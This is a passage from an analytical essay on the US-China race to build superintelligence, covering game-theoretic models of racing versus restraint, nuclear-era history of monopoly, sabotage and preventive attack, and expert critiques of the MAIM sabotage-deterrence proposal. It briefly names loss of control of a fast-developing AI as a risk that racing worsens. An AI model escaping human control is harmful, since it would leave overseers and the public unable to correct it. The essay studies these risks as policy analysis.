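The assumptions also imply that loss of control would be more harmful and more likely. A system that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's. A lead would be decisive only if progress were very fast, because rivals could otherwise catch up or interfere, and AI is hardest to control when progress is fast. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should consider the risk of losing control greater than someone who does not, but they do not estimate its probability.

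The remaining danger, which Patel raised with Aschenbrenner, is that whoever commands a superintelligence could overpower American institutions too. Katzke and Futerman add that racing worsens this threat to liberal democracy, because a fast, secret project gives the public no say in how to limit its commanders' power.

The whole argument assumes a decisive advantage, so it does not apply to people who want an American lead only for its economic benefits or for ordinary military strength. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

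### Two versions of the race

Advocates of racing often reply that mutual restraint would be better for everyone but that each country would cheat. This would make the race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but will race if they doubt that the other will hold back. In the tables below, 4 is a country's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and the American payoff comes first.

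**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

**Trust dilemma**

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States gets 4 instead of 3 by racing against a restrained China, and 2 instead of 1 by racing against a China that races, so it races whatever China does. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and get 2 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 3 each.

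The trust dilemma differs only in that mutual restraint is better than racing alone, because a country that races alone still risks war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both equilibria, and the American choice depends on the probability *p* that China will restrain itself:

- Restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*.
- Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.
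- Restraint is better when 1 + 3*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 1/2.

If the United States thinks China is 60 percent likely to hold back, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.6. At 40 percent, restraint is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4.

The trust required for restraint depends on the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. (Their printed table fits their description only if the column player's payoff comes first.) Restraint is then the better choice whenever *p* is above one-ninth. They conclude that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

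This conclusion is less secure than it looks, because in their example holding back alone is only slightly worse than mutual racing. If holding back alone meant permanent subjection and were worth −10 in the trust dilemma above, the United States would have to be more than 92 percent sure that China would hold back too in order to prefer restraint. Katzke and Futerman could answer that mutual racing might be almost as bad as subjection. The argument therefore works only if racing is terrible even for a country whose rival is already racing.

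### How large the danger has to be

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show how a prisoner's dilemma can turn into a game in which mutual restraint is stable. Two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development, and acceleration by either one lowers both countries' payoffs. Suppose that being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2. If both countries are careful, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, its chance rises to 80 percent. The extra 30 percentage points, multiplied by the difference of 8 between first and second place, are worth 2.4. If the reduction in each country's payoff is less than 2.4, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium.

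Abraham and colleagues also consider a race of many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round. Countries then care about the profits they make along the way as well as the final prize. If careful development is more profitable, restraint is easier to sustain while AGI still seems distant. As AGI approaches, those profits matter less and the temptation to accelerate grows. Root (2026) likewise concludes in another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, that adding cumulative existential risks to a model could create conditions for cooperation.

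*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the probability of disaster at which the race becomes a trust dilemma. The threshold is 10 percent if a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and 1 percent if it would be 99 times as bad.

At exactly these turning points, however, a country would hold back only if it were certain that its rival would too. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, and disaster is nine times as bad as losing, then at a 20 percent chance of disaster a country would hold back if it thought its rival was at least 44 percent likely to do the same. A small risk of disaster can therefore make an agreement possible but still hard to reach.

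### Whether rulers want what their countries want

All these models treat a country as a single person, but a ruler might prefer to win alone even if most citizens would prefer mutual restraint, since the ruler, not the citizens, would control the superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman give the loss of democratic checks as a reason not to race, but a ruler who disliked those checks might count it as a benefit.

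If an American president in the trust dilemma above values racing alone at 3.5 instead of 3, restraint is his better choice only if China is more than two-thirds likely to hold back. If he values racing alone at more than 4, he will race however much he trusts China. A Chinese leader who knows this will race too, even if he would have preferred mutual restraint, so one ambitious ruler is enough to prevent an agreement.

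But a ruler cannot enjoy power after a nuclear war or a disaster that kills everyone. In the LessWrong model, someone who expects to gain as much from winning as they would lose in a disaster will still prefer mutual restraint if the chance of disaster is above 50 percent. A commenter on the post points out that powerful people might also value winning because superintelligence could save them from ageing and death. An old leader might then accept a risk that younger citizens would refuse.

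Elections can also make a government's interests differ from the country's. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note that an American governing party faces a presidential election every four years, so it may prefer a policy that helps it now to one that helps the country later. The objection about rulers is therefore sound. Katzke and Futerman's argument works best for leaders who take the danger seriously and do not expect to gain much personally from victory.

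### The case for verification

Katzke and Futerman want each country to check what the other is doing rather than rely on goodwill. They draw on research into why arms control is rare. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspectors often learn either too little to prove that a country is complying or so much that they endanger its security. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that agreements are least likely to succeed when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is used throughout a country's armed forces and economy.

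AI in general presents both difficulties. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would present neither, because satellites could detect the exceptionally large data centres it would need, and no economy would yet depend on superintelligence. Auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips could supplement the satellites.

This was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. Companies are building enormous data centres for commercial use, and they use the models they sell to help develop the next ones. Satellite images can reveal such a data centre but not what its chips are doing. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over several sites or needed much less computing power.

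AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their argument, recommends that the United States and China start with talks between officials and technical experts to agree on the dangers and how to detect violations. The two countries might later create a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The article also urges President Trump to oppose superintelligence projects at home as well as abroad, which would give China some evidence of American restraint before any inspections began.

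### Why a worse disaster might not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion, arguing that once a race is under way, even the prospect of a global catastrophe will not slow it down. Tan explains why by comparing the race with a nuclear standoff.

Suppose a country is considering a nuclear first strike. The strike costs *I* to carry out. With probability *π* it destroys the enemy's weapons and wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise the enemy retaliates, and the country suffers a disaster that costs *D*. Waiting is worth 0, because deterrence keeps the peace. The country is indifferent between striking and waiting when:

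*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* = 0

To find the prize that would just justify a strike, move the costs to the other side and divide by *π*:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*

If *I* is 1, *π* is 0.5 and *D* is 100, the prize has to be worth (1 + 50)/0.5 = 102. If the disaster would be twice as bad, the prize has to be worth 202. A worse disaster makes a first strike less attractive, which is how nuclear deterrence is supposed to work.

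In a simple version of the AGI race, a country can deploy its system today, but if it waits, its rival will certainly deploy instead. Either system is safe with probability *π*, and an unsafe one harms both countries equally. The loser gets no share of the prize. The two choices are then worth:

- Deploy: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Wait: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster cost *D* is the same for both options, so it cancels out of the country's comparison whether it is 100 or 100,000. Deploying is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, so the prize *V* only has to be worth more than *I*/*π*, which is 2 with the same numbers.

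If the prize is worth 50, for example, deploying is worth 25 − 50 − 1 = −26 and waiting is worth −50. The country deploys because waiting is worse. It can expect to gain from deploying only when the prize is worth more than 102. Tan calls the range between 2 and 102 the "suicide region". The region grows as the disaster gets worse, because its upper limit rises while its lower limit stays the same.

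Tan's full equations agree with this simple version. He gives the loser a share *S* of the prize, so deploying first is worth (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* and following is worth *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*. The disaster cost cancels again, and the threshold is *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), which equals *I*/*π* when the loser gets nothing. Two of his proofs contain small errors. His condition for the region to exist includes *V*, although neither of the region's limits does, and he subtracts the limits in the wrong order when he calculates its width. Neither error changes the main result.

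The result depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If there is instead a probability *q* that the rival would also hold back, in which case nothing would happen, the threshold becomes (*I* + *q*(1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Setting *q* to 0 gives Tan's race, and setting it to 1 gives the nuclear standoff. A 10 percent chance that the rival would hold back raises the threshold from 2 to 12, and a 50 percent chance raises it to 52. Tan recognises the distinction, saying that Abraham and colleagues describe countries that can still decide whether to race, while he describes countries that are already racing.

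If a country thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's, the disaster cost matters again, but this time it encourages deployment. Suppose the United States believes its AI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and China's has a 50 percent chance. Going first would lower the risk of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth 10 when *D* is 100. Deploying costs only 1, so the United States would go first even if there were no prize. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and cites Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as people who justify moving fast by claiming to be more careful than their rivals.

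For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited AI accident would slow the race, since it would mainly raise estimates of *D*. But an accident that frightened both governments might also persuade each that the other would now hold back. That would raise *q*, and the size of the disaster would begin to deter them.

Tan proposes changing the payoffs. Developers could post money that they would forfeit if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate, though he concedes that nobody could post enough to cover global ruin. The winner could also share the prize. With the numbers above, the loser would have to receive 49.5 percent of it for the race to be as cautious as someone who cared equally about both countries would want. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both propose sharing some of the benefits of AI with outsiders, but the coalition would keep military superiority for itself, so the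 split would not be equal.

Tan thinks inspections would help mainly at the beginning of the race, when they could show that neither side was close to AGI. Near the end, they might show a country that it was about to lose and cause it to rush to deploy an unsafe system.

### When a pause is in each country's interest

Roussel and colleagues find more room for restraint. In their model, which has not yet been peer reviewed, two countries choose whether to race or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if the winner paused. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*, so a *C* of 5 means a catastrophe would be five times as bad as a safe win would be good.

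Their formulas give the following thresholds. The other rows each change one feature of the first.

| Situation | Both countries will keep to a joint pause if *C* is at least | Both will pause even against a racing rival if *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched countries, and the loser gets nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser of a safe race gets 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Twice as much technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
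| One country has an 88 percent chance of winning if both pause | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If an evenly matched country breaks a joint pause, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 percent. But because it is now racing, its chance of a safe win rises only to about 70 percent, and it creates a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. The first threshold is the point where this risk outweighs the gain of 20 percentage points, which happens if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

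A pause is therefore in each country's interest if both think a catastrophe would be bad enough. A less severe catastrophe is enough if the loser can still live well or if nobody is sure how to build superintelligence. If one country has a large lead, the catastrophe has to seem worse for both to pause. The leader has little to gain from racing, but the country behind may see it as its only chance. In the last row, when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other country races. The comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wants could make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing.

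Unlike in Tan's model, the cost of catastrophe affects a country's choice even when its rival is racing, because a country that "pauses" in these formulas can still win. In an evenly matched contest, it beats a racing rival 18 percent of the time, and nobody suffers a catastrophe when it does. A real moratorium would stop the work altogether. A country that stopped while its rival raced could not win and would face the same danger as if it had raced, so the cost of catastrophe would cancel out, as it does in Tan's model. The figures in the right-hand column therefore apply to slow and careful development, and do not show that a country should stop on its own.

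This objection is weaker against a joint pause. Suppose that nobody builds superintelligence during the pause, that each country values this outcome at 0.5, and that a country that cheats is certain to win. Cheating is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, and both countries will keep to the pause if *C* is at least 2.3. Someone who expects a catastrophe to kill everyone would probably set *C* much higher.

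Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They cite the 2023 open letter in which more than 30,000 people called for a six-month pause, the 28-country Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI, and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These show concern, but they are weak evidence of how much risk a government would accept to win, because it can fund a safety institute and still race.

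### The assumption behind each result

Armstrong and colleagues get their result by assuming that a team gains speed when it cuts precautions. If safety work took little time or made AI systems more useful, competition would do less harm. Katzke and Futerman assume that the people in power prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. Abraham and colleagues' conclusion depends on whether the shared danger outweighs the advantage of being first, and they assume that both countries make the same estimate. Roussel and colleagues rely on a similar comparison, but their case for pausing unilaterally also requires that a country can pause and still win.

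Tan reaches the opposite conclusion from those who favour restraint mainly because he assumes that the rival will deploy whatever happens. A greater shared danger gives both governments a reason to hold back while each can still influence the other's decision, but it no longer affects their choices once each is convinced that the other will go ahead anyway.

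## What nuclear history shows about monopoly and preventive attack

Governments have previously had to decide how to respond to a rival that might soon gain a decisive weapon. Advocates of a national AGI project cite the Manhattan Project, while advocates of deterrence or restraint cite the decades after it, when states sabotaged, bombed or considered bombing other countries' nuclear programmes.

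### How the Manhattan Project worked

The US Army took charge of the American bomb effort in the summer of 1942 and tested a weapon in July 1945. The work cost about $2 billion, or around $30 billion in today's money according to AI Frontiers. More than 80 percent of this went to factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. About 4 percent went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. An AI project would also spend most of its money on infrastructure, but companies already pay for that. The backers of Stargate, a private data-centre venture announced in January 2025, promised between $100 billion and $500 billion.

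The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked well at home but not against the Soviet Union. More than 100,000 people worked on the project at its peak, and most did not know what it was for. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, but Joseph Stalin had known about the project for years. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

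The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave the Soviet Union detailed designs of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of it. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. It could not save much more, because they still had to find uranium and build reactors. Stolen model weights need only chips to run, so Aschenbrenner has good reason to think theft would matter more in AI.

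The scientists who urged the United States to start the Manhattan Project feared a German bomb. In November 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was far from building one. Work continued at full speed, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign over the news. By then the project's leaders wanted the bomb for the war against Japan, and some also had the Soviet Union in mind. The leaders of an American AGI project might likewise find new reasons to continue if China turned out not to be racing.

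### What the American monopoly achieved

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. AI Frontiers credits the bomb with giving the country unparalleled international influence, and the bomb reassured Western European governments that faced a much larger Soviet army. But it did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union. During those four years the Soviet Union brought communist governments to power across Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The United States supplied the city by air and sent bombers to Britain as a warning, though those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs.

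Part of the explanation is that the United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. They expected it to destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry and kill as many as 2.7 million people. They did not expect it to force a surrender or to stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. The monopoly was therefore never a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Aschenbrenner could answer that robot factories would turn out new weapons much faster, but then his argument would depend on the industrial explosion as well as the intelligence explosion.

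Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet Union could build up an arsenal. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early war. In September 1950 the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. Truman publicly rejected preventive war. NSC 68, a strategy paper his officials had written that April, argued against it because bombing would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, Soviet forces could still occupy most of Europe and Asia, and many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

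American intelligence also misjudged when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date, but the first Soviet test took place in August 1949. A president relying on that estimate who waited until the last safe moment to attack would have been about four years too late.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

In the Second World War the Allies tried to stop Germany from getting heavy water, a rare form of water that German physicists wanted for a reactor. The water came from a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. A British raid in November 1942 failed when its gliders crashed, and the Germans shot the survivors. Norwegian commandos destroyed the plant's stock and its production cells in February 1943, but the plant was working again within months. American bombers attacked it that November. When the Germans tried to move the remaining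 heavy water to Germany, saboteurs sank the ferry that carried it, and 14 Norwegians died. The attacks probably delayed a German reactor. Nobody can say how long they delayed a German bomb, because Germany had decided in 1942 not to make a full-scale effort to build one.

In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, to prevent Iraq from using it to make plutonium. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq, then at war with Iran, did not strike back. It never rebuilt the reactor, but it began a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which ended only after the 1991 Gulf War. Political scientists still disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer. The new programme was hidden from the French technicians and international inspectors who had been able to watch Osirak. Sabotage could similarly drive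 AI development into places that rivals cannot see.

Israel had more success in Syria in 2007, when it bombed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Syria did not retaliate and, as far as anyone knows, did not start again. Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack until 2018. Its silence let the Syrian government deny that it had lost anything important, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

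Most experts attribute Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. The worm made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. It probably broke about 1,000 machines in 2009 and 2010. Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program range from a few months to two years. Iran replaced the machines, and its production of enriched uranium kept growing. American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on US banks and the oil company Saudi Aramco, and many analysts regard those attacks as retaliation.

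Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried a similar worm against North Korea's nuclear programme at about the same time. It failed because the Americans could not get the worm into the isolated computers that ran the programme. In 2017 *The New York Times* reported that President Obama had also ordered cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile tests. Many of those tests failed, though bad engineering may have been to blame. Later in 2017 North Korea successfully launched intercontinental missiles. North Korea did not openly retaliate for either operation.

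Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of what strategists expected. He thinks AI will change this, mainly because attackers will no longer be limited by the number of human experts they have. His forecast matters for MAIM because Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to rely on cyberattacks instead of missiles. So far, such attacks have delayed their targets' programs by a couple of years at best. A country with better AI could also use it to find and repair its own weaknesses, so it is hard to say whether AI would help attackers more than defenders.

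In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders, and the United States then bombed three of the sites. One of them, Fordow, was inside a mountain, and only the United States had conventional bombs heavy enough to threaten it. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and fired others at an American air base in Qatar after giving a warning. A ceasefire began after 12 days. In an early assessment that was leaked, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later claimed up to two years. International inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

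None of the countries openly attacked in these cases had nuclear weapons. North Korea already had them, and the reported operations against it were covert. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the North Korean case is probably the closest guide to how either would begin acting against the other.

### When states considered an attack and held back

American officials spent more than a year discussing whether to attack China's nuclear programme. In 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would cooperate, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not greatly change the balance of power and that an attack would delay it by only a few years. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb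 a month later.

The Americans had expected China to use plutonium, but the bomb contained enriched uranium. An attack on the reactor they suspected might therefore have started a war without stopping the test. The danger also turned out to be smaller than they had feared. In 1972, less than eight years after the test, President Nixon visited Beijing to improve relations.

During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, military advisers urged Kennedy to bomb the Soviet missile sites. He chose a naval blockade and a negotiated settlement, without knowing that the Soviet forces in Cuba already had nuclear weapons they could use against an invasion. Rendall and colleagues cite the crisis as evidence that the United States would risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. AI Frontiers notes that Kennedy put the chance of escalation to nuclear war at between one in three and even,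 and blames the arms race for bringing the country so close to destruction. The crisis is good evidence that being first to build the bomb did not make the United States safe for long, but it does not show that the country would have been safer if only the Soviet Union had built it.

Restraint toward North Korea ended worse than restraint toward China. In 1994 the Pentagon prepared a plan to strike North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but American officials feared a war that would devastate Seoul. They instead negotiated a freeze on plutonium production that lasted about eight years, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

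India considered attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s. In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, including during several military crises. Unlike MAIM, this agreement protects both programmes from attack. It suited both countries because neither expected the other's programme to make its own bombs useless.

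### What Burdette and Demelash expect in an AI race

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash ask whether states would go to war over AGI. They draw on research into earlier power shifts, including work by Fearon. In his theory, a state that is growing stronger cannot reliably promise not to abuse its future power, so a state in relative decline may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Burdette and Demelash assume that progress towards AGI continues, identify what makes such a war more or less likely, and work through three scenarios.

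A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes four variables from it:

- the size and character of the power shift that leaders expect
- how well an attack or other preventive measure would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

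The risk of a preventive attack is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they think the change will be rapid and the first country to have AGI will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

The framework's variables fit the nuclear cases fairly well. Israel considered Iraq an implacable enemy and could destroy its reactor in a single raid. Truman's advisers also expected a dangerous power shift, but they thought an attack on the Soviet Union would be costly and would probably fail. These cases offer only modest support for the framework, because much of the research behind it drew on the same history.

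Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This is plausible, since a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may have better weapons because of it, while a state without it would have to risk war against a stronger opponent based on a forecast. MAIM mainly concerns the opposite case, in which a country that is behind sabotages the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, China would also have to fear an American attack after the United States had won the race. The American nuclear monopoly is some evidence against their conclusion, because the United States had four years to attack the Soviet Union and did not. However, it had too few bombs to win quickly, and a country with AGI might not have that problem.

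Their remedy also conflicts with MAIM. They would spread AI work over several protected data centres, reducing the temptation to attack because destroying a few would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, whichever country is ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want large data centres to remain exposed. A country that scattered and protected its data centres would be harder to attack, but its rivals might conclude they had to act before it finished.

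Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes the paper to imply that teaching leaders how powerful AI could become may make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues agree that politicians who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction have little reason to attack, but they think this would change if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which also draws on the history of nuclear proliferation, points out that leaders who do not know what AGI will do may fear the worst, or may decide that the danger is too vague to justify a war.

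### Data centres in recent wars

Armed forces have already attacked data centres, though for other reasons. Microsoft reported that a Russian cruise missile hit a Ukrainian government data centre early in the 2022 invasion. About a week earlier, Ukraine had changed its law to let the government move its data to servers abroad, and the state's digital services survived. In March 2026, during the second war with Iran, Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Customers lost service, and Amazon advised them to move their work to other regions.

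The attacks in the Gulf confirm that fairly cheap weapons can disable a modern commercial data centre, as the former soldiers in the Gladstone study predicted. In both wars the victims limited the damage by using computers elsewhere. That would be harder for a developer in the middle of a very large training run, because few other sites have enough chips. But if the developer had stored recent copies of the model somewhere safe, it would lose mostly time and equipment. Neither attack was an attempt to stop a rival's AI research, so they provide little evidence about whether the victim of such an attempt would retaliate or negotiate.

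### How far the nuclear cases can guide AI policy

Attacks on nuclear programmes are rare, and some took place during wars already under way, as when Iran bombed Osirak in 1980 and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr later in the decade. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria partly because it expected little retaliation, so their weak responses do not show how China or the United States would respond. Sabotage that engineers mistook for an ordinary fault may be missing from the record. Every estimate of how long an attack delayed a programme depends on a guess about how fast the programme would have advanced otherwise, which is why experts still argue about Osirak more than 40 years later.

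The Cold War also gave governments time to learn, as Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, points out in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). The superpowers reached a fairly stable standoff only after years of work on strategy, diplomacy and contacts between their armed forces. In AI, the balance could change within weeks or months.

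Fissile material is also much easier to deny to a rival than software. Each bomb needs kilograms of it, made in large and unusual factories that may take years to replace if an attacker destroys them. An AI developer can copy a model in hours and keep the copies in several countries. The chips are harder to replace, but manufacturers make millions of them, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* puts the number of AI-related targets in each country in the hundreds. A nuclear test also shows that a country has a bomb, but no comparable event would reveal that a company had automated AI research.

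The largest training runs still need many thousands of advanced chips, which rivals can find and attack. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, warn that this could change, which might make a standoff based on threats of sabotage unstable.

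## Expert assessments of whether sabotage threats would deter

Specialists began publishing objections to MAIM within weeks of its proposal. Most accept that China would have reasons to stop an American superintelligence project but doubt that the threat of sabotage would persuade the United States to give it up.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, sets out the conditions for deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). A rival must be able to see the project and be both able and willing to sabotage it. It also needs a red line that it can explain clearly and that nobody can avoid crossing on the way to superintelligence. The threatened harm must outweigh what the government running the project hopes to gain, and that government's leaders must act on that comparison. Abecassis thinks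 MAIM does not meet several of these conditions, and other critics add that a strike could start a wider war.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Adam Khoja works with Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks also edits AI Frontiers, the magazine that published both the reply and one of the critiques.

### How much the nuclear comparison matters

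Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND wrote one of the first critiques of MAIM, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Mazarr later argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence because it depends on each side being able to strike first and succeed.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons survive to retaliate, and those weapons will almost certainly reach their targets. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand the situation. They think AI lacks four of these features: an obvious line, visibility, a known attacker and shared understanding.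 They are unsure about the other three.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they used the nuclear comparison mainly for teaching. They say MAIM does not require weapons that survive an attack, because the saboteur acts first. They also say it does not require a known attacker, because a government that expects sabotage may abandon a project even if it would never learn who was responsible.

They are right about surviving weapons and partly right about the attacker's identity. Anonymity can even help a saboteur because, as Mueller notes in his chapter for Perry World House, a country can hardly deter covert attacks by threatening punishment if it might not know whom to punish. But the saboteur also wants a settlement, and a government that cannot tell whether China or Russia ruined its training run does not know whose demands to meet.

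### Whether rivals could see the project

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), describes two mistakes that poor information could cause. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what was actually a new national cloud service. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until China had superintelligence.

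Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but better algorithms and more efficient use of data can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had developed for considerably less money than leading American models cost. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them. This is good evidence that intelligence agencies can miss a cheap way of catching up, but weaker evidence that they would miss an attempt to gain a large lead over every rival, which would probably take many more chips.

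Arnold also worries about the number of places to watch. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps foreign analysts, but their laboratories are harder to infiltrate. A government that feared sabotage might also spread false information to make its work look less advanced.

Inspections would help with most of this. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give governments the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government needs to monitor its rival before it can make a convincing threat, but it needs the threat to get permission to monitor. It could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival let inspectors in, but the rival would probably resist this as blackmail.

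Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to start with the spying they already do and add inspections later, which partly answers the objection. Satellites and spies may provide enough information to support a crude threat against an enormous new data centre, and that threat might win some access. But they probably can't establish how much of a company's research its AI systems are doing, which governments would need to know to apply the proposed red line.

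In Perry World House's collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that requires military AI systems to use distinct hardware or verifiable marks, so that they are easier to recognise. This could make some weapons easier to monitor, but an AI system that improves other AI systems can begin as ordinary commercial software.

### Whether red lines have to be exact

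The clearest red line proposed is fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this is about the latest point at which a rival could respond. A company could use its models for ordinary programming one month and for automated research the next. If superintelligence followed quickly, the rival might have no time to detect the change and act.

A government could set the threshold earlier, at models capable of automating research, but developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. A model trained to write better software usually becomes more useful for AI research too. Developers can also make a finished model much more capable with further training and better tools, so a model that was below the threshold when inspectors tested it might exceed it later.

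The United States might also approach the line in small steps, a tactic known as salami slicing. Suppose AI systems do half of a company's research this year and a little more each month. China would struggle to justify an attack when the share rose from 80 to 82 percent, or at any later step.

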